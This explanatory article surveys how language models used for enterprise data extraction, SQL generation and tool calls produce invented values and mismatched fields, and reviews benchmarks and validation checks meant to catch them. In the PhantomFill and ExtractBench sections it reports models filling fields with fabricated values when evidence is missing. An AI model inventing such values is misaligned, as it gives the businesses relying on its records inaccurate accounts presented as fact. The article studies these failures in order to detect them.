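# Hallucination and schema drift in enterprise uses of language models, and the checks proposed against them

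## How companies use language models to fill records, and what goes wrong

Companies use language models to turn documents into database records, write database queries, fill in forms and operate other software. Two failures recur. In a hallucination, the model produces a value that its source does not support, such as a payment deadline for an invoice that has none. In schema drift, the names, types or layout of a record's fields stop matching what the receiving software requires. Simple code can often catch a misnamed field, but an invented deadline is harder to catch because it can be in the correct format.

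### From tokens to fields

Companies usually do this work with a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains on a very broad body of text and that customers apply to many different tasks. A company that wants the figures from its electricity bills no longer has to build and train a model to read them; it can write instructions for an existing one. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from constructing models to orchestrating them, and measures how precisely two such models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small, read electricity invoices without further training.

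A language model produces text one token at a time. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, define tokens as the basic units of a model's input and output; in text, a token is typically a word, a piece of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

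P(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

No term in this product measures whether the output is true or correctly formatted. Both depend on how well the training and the prompt have shaped the probabilities. Each token also constrains the ones after it. Suppose the model has just written `"due_date":`. The next token could begin the word `null`, which marks an empty value, or it could be an opening quotation mark. After a quotation mark, some text has to follow, and the most likely text there is a date, whether or not the invoice contains one.

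Business software can do little with prose. A person can read "the total comes to 1,440.00 with tax" and know what to pay, but a payments program needs the number in a field named `total` so it can do arithmetic on it. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026) point out in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* that companies rarely use model output only as text to read; they parse it, store it, join it with other company data or let it trigger actions.

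The common format for such data is JSON, a text format made up of named fields. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes it as one of the world's most widely used formats for exchanging data between applications. Sender and receiver also need a schema, an agreed list of the fields in a record with their names, types, nesting and permitted values. JSON Schema is the standard language for writing one, and it is still being developed. *JSON Schema* (2026), a draft specification from the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, tells implementers not to replace the widely used versions with it yet.

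### The path of one invoice

Take an invoice with a net amount of 1,200.00, tax at 20% of 240.00 and a total of 1,440.00. It states no due date. The company's schema for it might read:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "net":      {"type": "number"},
    "tax":      {"type": "number"},
    "total":    {"type": "number"},
    "due_date": {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["net", "tax", "total", "due_date"],
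  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The three amounts must be numbers. The due date may be text or null. All four fields must appear, and the last line forbids any others.

An invoice arrives as a PDF or a scan, which software first turns into text. The pipeline in *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) chooses a parsing method based on the invoice's complexity, then translates the text into English if necessary before extracting fields. The model works from the parsed text, so it can't recover a digit lost during parsing.

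Next, a program assembles the prompt from the text, the schema and some instructions. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a comparison of nine models, includes a basic prompt that calls for a single JSON object matching the schema, with no prose, explanation or code fences (the marks that set off code in a chat window). A stricter version adds that the first character must be an opening brace. The invoice pipeline's prompt also includes instructions to extract only the requested fields and leave missing ones null or empty. Text inside the schema can act as an instruction too. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) moved identical category definitions between the prompt and the schema's field descriptions across ten model configurations, and found that how much a model relied on the schema text varied by model.

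The model returns a string of characters. A parser, which is ordinary code, tries to read the string as JSON and fails if a comma is missing or the model has put an introductory sentence before the data. A validator then compares the parsed object with the schema. If the object passes, the program writes it to the database for later use in a payments program or a tax return.

Companies can place controls at several points in this process. While the model is writing, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required format. In application validation, ordinary code checks the finished output before accepting it. "Guardrail" is a loose term for any automatic control that constrains, checks, repairs or blocks a model's output.

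A correct record of the invoice looks like this:

```json
{"net": 1200.00, "tax": 240.00, "total": 1440.00, "due_date": null}
```

Four faulty versions each differ from it in one field:

| The changed field | Fits the schema? | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| `"due_date": "2026-12-31"` | Yes | Hallucination: the invoice has no due date |
| `"total": 1400.00` | Yes | Wrong value: the invoice has a total, and it is 1,440.00 |
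| `"amount_total": 1440.00` instead of `"total"` | No | Structural failure: a required field is missing and an unknown one is present |
| `"total": "1440.00"` | No | Structural failure: text where the schema requires a number |

The validator rejects the two records whose values all match the invoice and accepts the two that contain a false value. Structural validity, meaning that an output parses and satisfies its schema, therefore differs from value accuracy, the share of fields whose values are correct. An output that satisfies its schema but contains at least one incorrect value is a valid-but-wrong output. Value accuracy also does not reflect the consequences of an error. The record with the invented date and the record with the wrong total both have three of four fields correct, but the first leads to payment on an arbitrary day and the second underpays the supplier by 40.00.

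The renamed field fails only because this schema is strict. If the schema had not required `total` and had allowed extra fields, the record with `amount_total` would have passed, and the payments program would have found no total. *O-Funnel* (2026), which deals with documents whose layout keeps changing, says a renamed field usually produces a null without raising an error, and the null is discovered downstream. A changed type is more likely to cause a visible error. In an example from *Not Your Usual Type(s)* (2026), one step of a data pipeline starts writing a passenger's class as "First" instead of the number 1, and a later step fails when it tries to join two tables on that column.

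### Hallucination, omission and the empty field

Researchers use "hallucination" in several senses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reserves it for plausible falsehoods, a special case of model errors. That definition fits a chatbot answering questions about the world better than it fits a record, which is checked against its source document. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a more useful distinction between factuality, which must be judged against an outside authority, and hallucination, which need only be judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use. Even if the invented due date matched the supplier's usual terms, it would still be a hallucination, because the invoice does not state it.

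The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) makes the same allowance. It separates extrinsic hallucinations, which add content that the source cannot confirm but that may well be true, from intrinsic ones, which contradict the source. Under this scheme, the total of 1,400.00 is also a hallucination. People who work on data extraction often define hallucination more narrowly. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from PDFs, distinguishes between producing a value that is absent from the source and extracting a value incorrectly. This distinction is partly a convention, since 1,400.00 doesn't appear on the invoice either, but it is useful in practice. A reviewer can find the correct total on the page, whereas the invoice gives no due date, so that field should be empty.

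Omission is the opposite error, in which a value in the source is missing from the output. Ferguson and colleagues note that a hallucination puts false information into a company's systems, while an omission loses true information. To tell the two apart, they track whether a field holds a value, holds an explicit null, or has no key in the record.

The official JSON Schema reference page *null* states that a null value is not equivalent to an absent one. In the documentation of dottxt, a company that makes software for structured output, a missing key means that nobody asked or that the field does not apply, while a null means "we asked, but the answer is unknown". A database that merges the two can no longer show which fields a company never collected. A null from a language model should be read with some caution, because the model can write `null` for a due date that is plainly on the page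 and the record will still fit the schema.

A schema can push a model towards inventing values. When OpenAI released its strict output mode in August 2024, the software developer and blogger Willison noted that every key had to be listed as required. Under that rule, the due date must appear in every record. If the schema's author makes it a text-only field and forgets to allow null, the model can leave it empty only by returning an empty string or a filler phrase.

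### Where "schema drift" comes from

The term "schema drift" is older than the use of language models to fill records. It comes from data engineering, where programmers build pipelines that copy tables from one system to another on a schedule, and the team that owns a source table may change it without telling anyone. A related early term was "data drift". In BigDATAwire's *Keeping on Top of Data Drift* (2016), Girish Pancha, co-founder of the data company StreamSets, described third-party data in which something that used to arrive in field 1 was now in field 20.

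*A Semantic Schema for Data Quality Management in a Multi-Tenant Data Platform* (2019) lists adding, modifying, removing and renaming as the four basic operations on a schema. All except adding break the programs that use the affected fields. On the platform the paper describes, 64% of the schema updates that engineers merged between April 2015 and March 2017 contained something other than an addition.

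By 2020 "schema drift" was the name of a feature in Microsoft's data tools, and Kromer (2020), in *How to Handle Evolving Database Schemas in your ETL*, explained how to switch it on. The product documentation, *Schema drift in mapping data flow*, defines schema drift as frequent changes to a source's metadata, in which fields, columns and types are added, removed or changed. Song and He (2021), in *Auto-Validate*, used the term for columns that appear in or disappear from upstream data. Tu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Validate by-History*, worked with 2,000 production pipelines at Microsoft and stressed that data faults of this sort tend to produce wrong results without crashing any program. They also called their data checks "guardrails", a word now more familiar from AI products. *Shift schema drift left* (2026) opens with the complaint that many data systems still detect schema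 drift too late.

"Schema drift" originally described a setting in which one system consumes data from another and the producing system changes. Writers on language models have used the phrase both when the model produces the data and when it consumes it.

Output drift occurs when the schema stays fixed but the structure that the model returns changes. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues list schema drift, missing or renamed fields, and mismatched types among the faults that follow when a program treats free text as structured data. In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) asked models to store facts in a fixed format of entity, predicate and value. The predicate served as a field name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote `was_born_in` where they expected `birth_place`. A search for `birth_place` would then miss the fact without raising an error. This happened even with the temperature,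 the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Unlike in the database case, nobody had altered anything. A schema check that required only some text in the predicate field would also have accepted `was_born_in`. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a slower version, in which field names or nesting shift while repair code accepts each new variant without warning.

In interface drift, the model is the consumer, and the schema, tool definition or source table changes while the model or its instructions still assume the old one. This matters most for tool calls, in which a model requests that a named piece of software run with stated arguments. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) counts a tool's description, the schema of its arguments and the list of available tools as parts of the interface. It uses "schema drift" only for the renaming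 of arguments. Suppose a payments tool renames its argument from `total` to `amount_total`, while an old example in the model's instructions still shows `total`. The model copies the example and the call fails. The mismatch looks the same as the one in the invoice record, but here the outdated instructions caused it.

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) uses "output drift" in a wider sense, for any difference between repeated runs, because bank auditors may demand identical answers. By the paper's strictest measure, a summary has drifted if one word changes between runs, even though its structure is the same and the receiving software can still process it.

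### Four questions for a check

The first check on an output is whether it parses, and the second is whether it fits the schema. The invoice record with `amount_total` parses but doesn't fit the schema. OpenAI's older JSON mode and its newer Structured Outputs both ensure valid JSON, but OpenAI promises adherence to a schema only for Structured Outputs.

A grounding check tests whether a value appears in the source document or follows from it. The system in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) looks for an exact match, then a near match, and also checks for the value beside an expected label such as "Total:". The label check is needed because a real figure can be put in the wrong field, as when the net amount of 1,200.00 is entered as the total. The system also applies business rules that require the tax and total to reconcile and the invoice date to precede the due date. The wrong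 total of 1,400.00 fails both kinds of check, because it is not in the source and does not equal the net amount of 1,200.00 plus 240.00 in tax. The invented due date satisfies the date rule, so only the grounding check catches it.

A correct record can still lead to a harmful action, for example if the company has already paid the invoice it describes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a case from GitHub's MCP server, a connector through which language models operate the code-hosting service. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a request to create a repository that specifies only a name, but version 1.3 makes the repository public by default and version 1.4 makes it private. If software prepares the request for version 1.4 and version 1.3 carries it out, a user who wanted a private repository gets a public one, even though the request parses, fits the schema and contains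 no wrong value.

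## Wrong and invented values in data extracted from documents

A schema that allows `null` lets a model leave the due date empty when an invoice doesn't state one, but the model may still invent a date. This happens partly because of how developers train and test models, and partly because of the schema itself.

### Why a model fills a blank

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares models to students sitting an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 30% chance of being right expects 0.3 points from guessing and none from leaving a blank, and guessing has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right is above zero. The paper proves more generally that under right-or-wrong marking, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

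Developers train models towards behaviour that scores well and compare them on public benchmarks. A habit of guessing can therefore survive if the benchmarks reward it, even though the model doesn't calculate these odds when it fills in a form. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines mark each answer right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know".

Leaving an optional field empty can be correct, unlike leaving an exam question blank. Suppose an invoice carries a date with no label, and the model gives a 40% chance that it is the due date and a 60% chance that the invoice has no due date. If the scorer gives a point for a correct `null`, leaving the field empty earns 0.6 points on average and filling in the date earns 0.4. If the scorer looks only at fields that have a value in the reference record, the date still earns 0.4 points on average but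 `null` earns nothing, so the model does best by filling every field. But if the odds are reversed, both scorers favour the date, and four in ten such dates are wrong. A company that pays its suppliers on those dates may want the model to fill the field only when the probability is much higher than 50%.

The remedy that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes is to state such a threshold, t, in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

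p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points. Even a date with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0, against zero for leaving the field empty.

Supplying the source document doesn't remove the incentive to guess. The paper's argument also covers models that look up sources before answering, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess when the search is inconclusive. A separate result concerns facts recalled from memory. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That result matters less for extraction, where the answer should come from the page. The paper shows what right-or-wrong marking rewards but does not measure how much of any model's invention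 comes from that reward.

The form itself has an effect, which Usman (2026) tested in *PhantomFill* by giving thirteen models questions that had no answer and changing only the format of the response. Some questions asked the models to describe the public reaction to social media posts that showed thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but not the text of the replies. Other inputs were support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. For the social media posts, the table gives the share of model responses that contained invented content.

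| Model | Prose | Fields that allow "insufficient evidence" | Required fields with no way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine models with downloadable weights | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 plainly detected that the evidence was missing, since it stated this in prose, and it used the schema's option for reporting missing evidence whenever there was one. Haiku's rate in the last column is 0%, but in all 40 trials it wrote an explanation, which a company's parser would reject, instead of the JSON. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials.

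The type of field also mattered. In the support-ticket test, GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood in 20 of 20 trials, choosing from a closed list with no "unknown" option. For instance, it inferred "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. The schema also required a quotation from the customer, but that field accepted free text, and GPT-5.5 wrote that no quote was available instead of inventing one.

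Usman suggests that training teaches models to treat the schema as a hard rule and admitting ignorance as a softer preference. That explanation fits GPT-5.5 well but Sonnet less well, since Sonnet invented reactions in prose before any schema appeared. The task may also exaggerate the effect, because people do infer moods from indirect signs, whereas an invoice either states a due date or doesn't. Sonnet's rate of invention on one task was a poor guide to its behaviour on another. It described imaginary crowds in 90% of trials but refused to fill in the form for a customer with no transcript in all 20. When Usman supplied the transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals were a response to the missing evidence.

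Some tests instruct models to fill in missing values. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting structured data from images, tells the model to fill a missing required field with the schema's default or, if the field has a closed list, with the first permitted value. The model must write `#` for missing text and may use `null` only where the schema explicitly allows it. A `#` is easy to recognize as a filler, but a value from a closed list may not be. If a payment status field permits "paid" and "unpaid", in that order, an invoice that doesn't mention payment is recorded as paid.

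### Common extraction errors

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), of the document software company LlamaIndex, sort recurring extraction errors, including invented values, by the kind of document that tends to cause them. Their benchmark, *ExtractBench*, shares only its name with the one by Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI.

A model may fill in boxes that the applicant left blank, and dense forms such as tax forms and permit applications have many of these. One of the LlamaIndex examples is a statement from Medi-Cal, California's public health insurance, that lists claims and the service lines under them. The status of each service line is blank. A system from the company Datalab filled it with the status of the claim above, so the extracted record shows that the insurer approved a line when the page gives no decision on it. On the same page, GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, entered the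 column heading "RECIPIENT NAME" as a patient's name.

In long reports, the usual problem is choosing the wrong occurrence of a figure, which may appear many times when only one occurrence is right for the record. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a harder follow-up from the same company, gives the example of a fund's shareholding report with later amendments attached. One holding is listed at 181,170 in the original table and at 164,865 in a later table. Only the later figure is correct because, according to a note on page 2, a restatement replaces the earlier tables in full. A system that misses the note can get 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong.

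A similar error is to swap two values from the same document. A utility bill may list an electricity meter number and a gas meter number in much the same format. An invoice may carry similarly formatted supplier, customer and account numbers, as well as an invoice date and a delivery date. Searching the page for the extracted value will not reveal a swap, just as it will not reveal a net amount entered as the total.

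A model extracting a long list can stop early after reading the first rows correctly, merge two rows, or attach an address to the wrong creditor. The LlamaIndex collection includes a bankruptcy list with 8,624 addresses and an unclaimed-property list with 26,725 rows. Unless the schema states how many rows to expect, a list that stops at row 500 still passes schema validation.

### Three benchmarks

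Three benchmarks from 2026 measure these errors, including *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026). The three differ a good deal in their tasks and in their criteria for a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Published | Material | Systems | When a value counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson and colleagues | February 2026 | 35 PDFs, 5 schemas | 6 models | By a rule set for each field; a model judges free text |
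| Singh and colleagues | April 2026 | 5,000 text records, 209 records from page images, 115 from meetings | 21 models | Only if it matches the reference exactly |
| LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* | July 2026 | 370 documents, 4,869 pages, 67 document types | 14 systems | If it matches after tidying of dates and spaces; the order of records is ignored |

### Short texts, page images and meetings

Singh and colleagues gave each model a text, a question and a schema. The texts were Wikipedia passages, page images that software had converted to text, and meeting transcripts made by people. The scores therefore leave out the errors in reading scans or recognising speech that a company's own pipeline would add.

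The best value accuracy was 83.0% on text (GLM-4.7), 67.2% on page images (Gemma-4-31B) and 23.7% on meetings (Gemini 2.5 Flash). Structure was much less of a problem. In the combined results, GPT-5.4's output satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time but matched the whole reference record only 46.9% of the time. The Wikipedia texts carry about 93% of the weight in those combined figures. The whole-record figure excludes the meetings, where no model got more than 0.9% of records entirely right.

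Some of the lost accuracy comes from real errors. One meeting was about a product for people aged "15 to 35 years", and a model returned "25 to 35". Another model added "American" to the description of a country music artist whose nationality was not in the passage. But the scoring also penalizes harmless differences. "United States" counts as wrong if the reference has "American", as does "First of December" if the reference has "December 1st". A correct list in a different order loses points for every item out of place. One sample schema requires a free-text field called `reasoning`, and under the exact-match rule a model's explanation would have to repeat the reference word for word to count as correct.

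A second score in the same benchmark gives partial credit for shared words. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. On the meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 46.4% by this measure, about twice its exact-match score of 23.7%, so wording accounts for some of the poor result. But partial credit can rank a wrong value above a correct one. The wrong age range "25 to 35" shares two words with the correct answer, "15 to 35 years", and scores 2 × 2/7, or 0.57. The correct date "First of December" shares only one word with "December 1st" and scores 2 × 1/5, or 0.40. Neither score therefore gives the true share of acceptable values, and the 23.7% does not mean that three quarters of the values were false.

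Singh and colleagues also switched off reasoning, the step-by-step working that many models can write before answering, wherever the provider allowed it. They argue that the answers are already in the text and that companies usually run extraction this way. But the text records come from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, so the task involves some inference. The results are for fast, cheap extraction, and the same models might well do better with reasoning on.

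Two other doubts are smaller. Samples suggested that about 3% of the text records had errors in their reference answers, far too few to explain why the best model matched the entire reference answer for only 52.6% of text records. JigsawStack, the company behind the benchmark, also ranks its own extraction model, Interfaze-Beta, but that model came sixth of 21, so the ranking does little to promote it.

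### Large schemas and long documents

The schemas in that benchmark are small, with a median of four or five fields. Ferguson and colleagues tested much larger ones. Their largest has 369 fields and covers the financial reports that companies file with the US securities regulator. They ran each of six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on seven of these reports, and none of the 42 attempts produced valid output.

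That result is weaker evidence of wrong values than it seems. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the output had a stray comma before a closing brace, which a strict parser rejects but simple repair code could remove. In another 19, the model returned nothing usable. The benchmark's headline pass rate, 4.6% across all fields, has the same problem, because these reports supply 84% of the fields and every field in an invalid record counts as failed. Among valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed, although these outputs probably came from the easier cases.

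The sports results in the collection show the opposite pattern. Of 30 attempts, 27 gave valid output, but only 45 of 360 fields (12.5%) passed. The schema has 12 fields, and much of the content sits in nested lists of athletes. The scoring marks down a whole list for differences in its structure even when most of the names and times are right, so the share of correct individual values was considerably higher than 12.5%.

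Long input mattered less than long output. The credit agreements averaged 137 pages but required only 13 fields, and the four models that could read them passed between 81% and 87% of those fields. (Anthropic's service did not accept PDFs over 100 pages, so both Claude models scored zero.) Research papers required only 16 fields, but one was a list of citations that could run past 100 items, and just 39% of attempts gave valid output.

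The LlamaIndex team examined long output more closely. Their main score, F1, combines precision, the share of returned values that are correct, with recall, the share of expected values that the system found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

A system that correctly returns the first 250 rows of a 1,000-row list has a precision of 100%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 40%. For ordinary fields, this scorer gives credit for a correct `null` and lowers both precision and recall for an invented value, so it doesn't reward filling every blank.

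The team compared coding agents and specialised services with models that produce the whole record in a single call. A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop and can open files, write and run programs, and revise its answer. The table shows average F1 by document length.

| System | Up to 10 pages | 11–50 pages | Over 50 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, single call | 87.9% | 69.8% | 27.9% |
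| GPT-5.4 Nano, single call | 77.4% | 76.4% | 35.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (agent) | 90.1% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (agent) | 95.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus (service) | 96.6% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Reducto Deep Extract (service) | 94.2% | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Extend Max Context (service) | 92.0% | 78.8% | 51.3% |
| Datalab (service) | 62.8% | 73.8% | 40.5% |

Gemini's score fell on long documents almost entirely because it left out records. Its precision there was 83.7%, but its recall was only 26.5%. On tables with more than a thousand rows, it scored 1.5%. An agent can avoid producing the whole list in one long reply by writing a short program that goes through the table row by row.

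However, agents and specialised services can still do worse on long documents. Codex's score fell by 17 points, again mostly because it omitted records, and the scores of Extend and Datalab fell much further. The long group contains only 20 documents, so one total failure moves its average by five points.

The comparison between approaches is also slightly uneven, because the two single-call models in the table are cheaper, while the agents ran on flagship models. When the team ran GPT-5.5 in a single call, it scored 88.7% over the whole collection, against 93.6% inside Codex. Some of the agents' lead therefore comes from the stronger model. But a bigger model alone didn't always help, as Gemini Pro scored 78.2% overall, slightly below Gemini Flash at 79.8%.

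LlamaExtract, which ranks first, is LlamaIndex's own product. It scored 95.6% overall against 93.6% for Codex, which the team ran at low reasoning effort with a limit of 20 minutes per document. Different settings might have changed the order. For real documents other than scanned forms, the team accepted a value as a candidate reference answer if several extraction systems all agreed on it, and people reviewed the disputed values. A misreading shared by all the systems could therefore become the reference answer. The finding that single-call models drop rows from long lists is much more reliable than the ranking, because the gap is large and the contents of the synthetic lists are known exactly.

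### Pointing to the source of a value

A reviewer can check a value much faster if the system shows where on the page it came from. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* also scores how well systems do this. At the page level, a system gets credit if it extracts the correct value and names the right page. At the word level, it must also draw a box around the right words, and the overlap between its box and the reference box must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

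| Service | Right value and page (F1) | Right value and words (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 84.9% | 46.4% |
| Reducto Deep Extract | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| Extend Max Context | 48.9% | 25.1% |
| Datalab | 48.5% | 2.0% |

The best service found the right page for most values but the right words for fewer than half. Knowing the page is of limited use on a dense form, because the reviewer still has to find the value among a dozen similar ones. A wrong value scores zero in both columns even if its box is in the right place, so the scores combine reading errors with location errors.

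All the single-call models and coding agents scored zero. They return no locations by default, and the prompt for the agents asked only for the data, so the zeros do not show that the models cannot find the source. In *ExtractBench Pro*, four months later, the company asked the agents for evidence, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra reached a grounding F1 of 72.2%, ahead of the best LlamaExtract version at 66.2%. The agents still did badly on calculated values, where they tended to cite labels that appear literally in the document and leave out the figures and rules behind the calculation.

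### Results for newer models

Most models in these three studies now have successors. According to *ExtractBench Pro*, published in November 2026, many extraction systems score above 95% on the main measures of most existing benchmarks. Its own 100 documents are synthetic and deliberately hard, with diagrams, maps, private terminology and totals that follow rules stated many pages away.

Claude Code with Opus 5.5 extracted 61% of these documents without error and had an average F1 of 93.1%. The figures were 59% and 96.3% for Codex with GPT-6 Astra, and 56% and 92.7% for the strongest version of LlamaExtract. For 84 of the 100 documents, at least one of the three made no errors, so they often fail on different documents.

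These figures are weak evidence of performance on ordinary invoices, because the team ran pilot systems on each document and kept only the documents that few or none of them could extract perfectly. Some of those systems also appear in the results. There was only one run per document, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. A company that needs an answer while a customer waits also could not count on these scores. The agents had up to three hours per document; under a 30-minute limit, Opus 5.5 would have fallen from 61 perfect documents to 51, and its average F1 from 93.1% to 75.4%.

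### From accurate fields to accurate records

An accuracy of 98% per field sounds close to perfect, but a payments program uses the whole record. If each field is right with probability p, and an error in one field makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply. The chance that all n fields are right is

pⁿ

If each field has a 98% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a record with two fields has a 0.98 × 0.98, or 96.0%, chance of being entirely correct. For a record with 20 fields, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or about 66.8%, so about one record in three contains at least one error.

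| Accuracy per field | 20-field records fully correct | 100-field records fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35.8% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 66.8% | 13.3% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

To get 90% of 20-field records fully right under the same assumption, a system needs about 99.5% accuracy on each field.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. At 98% accuracy, a 20-field record has 0.4 errors on average, but the share of fully correct records can be anywhere from 60% to 98%, depending on where the errors fall. If 19 fields are always right and the due date is right only 60% of the time, average accuracy is 98%, but 40% of the records contain an error. If instead 2% of the invoices are such poor scans that every field comes out wrong, and the rest are perfect, average accuracy is still 98%, and so is the share of fully correct records. The first case is easier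 to manage, because a company could send just the due date to a person, an option that a later section discusses.

Extraction errors often cluster in the same documents. The documents with charts and maps in *ExtractBench Pro* have about 54 values each, and Opus 5.5 had an average F1 of 97.8% on them. If the errors were independent, about 30% of those documents would be extracted perfectly, but 80% were. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the documents vary in size, but the gap is large. One obvious cause is that a single mistake can make many values wrong. In one broadcasting report, overlooking the cap on a single programme's audience points makes 21 of the 35 expected values wrong.

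Clustering can also cause systems to rank differently on the two measures. GPT-6 Astra's average F1 over the whole benchmark was about three points higher than Opus 5.5's, but Opus 5.5 had two more perfect documents.

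## Wrong measures and wrong records in database queries and multi-step tasks

A reviewer can check an extracted due date against the invoice. A query's answer is harder to check because the database computes it, and it can be wrong even when every stored row is right. Similarly, when a model takes an action, a well-formed request can still update the wrong customer's account.

### A query that counts revenue twice

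SQL is the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a company keeps its sales in two tables. `orders` has one row per order:

| order_id | total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 |

`order_lines` has one row per product in an order:

| order_id | product | amount | ship_month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | desk | 700 | March |
| 1 | chair | 300 | March |
| 2 | lamp | 500 | March |

A manager asks for the revenue from orders shipped in March. The totals are in one table and the shipping months in the other, so the model joins them:

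```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o
JOIN order_lines l ON l.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE l.ship_month = 'March';
```

The join produces one row for every matching pair of order and line. Order 1 has two lines, so its total appears twice, and the database returns 1,000 + 1,000 + 500 = 2,500 instead of the correct 1,500. The query runs without error because all its tables and columns exist, and the manager sees only a single plausible number.

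The two tables differ in grain, the level of detail that one row represents. Summing `l.amount` instead gives the correct 1,500. `SUM(DISTINCT o.total)` also gives 1,500 here, but it would count orders with the same total only once.

A test on data where every order has just one line would miss the error, because the faulty query would return the right answer. *SpotIt* (2025) constructs small databases on which a model's query and the reference query return different results. In one case, the model's query counts two records, while the reference query counts one because it removes duplicates first.

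Queries that run often contain errors of this kind. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on 500 questions about a standard synthetic business database. Without the table and column names, the model mostly invented them, and only 12 queries ran. With the names in the prompt and a check on the finished query, 487 ran, but 174 of those returned the wrong result. The paper estimates that 60–70% of the wrong results came from aggregating at the wrong level or leaving out a grouping column. The model was told when a result was wrong and given one more attempt, but it fixed none of them.

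Newer models show a similar imbalance. In *AskWise* (2026), 177 of GPT Sol's queries ran but matched neither of two reference answers, while six failed to run. In a sample of 100 mismatches from GPT Sol and a second model, the most common discrepancy was in the output columns (46 cases), while 28 involved the choice of table or join and 27 involved aggregation. Some of the column discrepancies were harmless. For example, one query returned a business's opening year and staff size in the order the question requested, while the reference reversed them.

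A benchmark's reference queries can also be wrong. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) corrected queries that left out joins or counted the same user more than once. One reference query tested for more than 10 when the question specified "over 1,000".

### Approved definitions and the GROUND experiment

A query can join the right tables and still calculate revenue incorrectly, because a company may exclude cancelled orders or warranty work and column names rarely make that clear. Many companies record these decisions in a semantic layer, which *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes as a formal mapping between business terms and the physical database. The layer holds the agreed definition of each measure and restricts which joins and filters a query can use.

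In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), who work for the semantic-layer software company Cube, tested adding a 4 KB document of such definitions to the prompt. On the same 100 retail questions, the accuracy of three models rose from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7%. Nearly a third of the answers were still wrong, and the setup did not force the models to follow the definitions.

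Sasidharan Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, added enforcement. The GROUND system gives the model approved definitions and then checks each query before it runs. If a query breaks a rule, the software returns a list of violations, and the model can revise the query up to three times or decline to answer. The checks cover most of the paper's eight error types:

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
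|---|---|---|
| Schema | The query uses a table or column that does not exist | An imaginary `dealer_profit_summary` table |
| Metric | The model invents or changes a business formula | A made-up formula for customer lifetime value |
| Join | The query links tables in an unapproved way | Joining vehicles directly to repair-order lines |
| Grain | The query counts or sums at the wrong level | Counting repair-order lines as repair orders |
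| Filter | The query omits a required condition | Including warranty work in customer-paid revenue |
| Security | The query ignores limits on what the user may see | Showing a regional user dealers nationwide |
| Explanation | The answer gives a cause without evidence | Blaming staffing for a fall in revenue |
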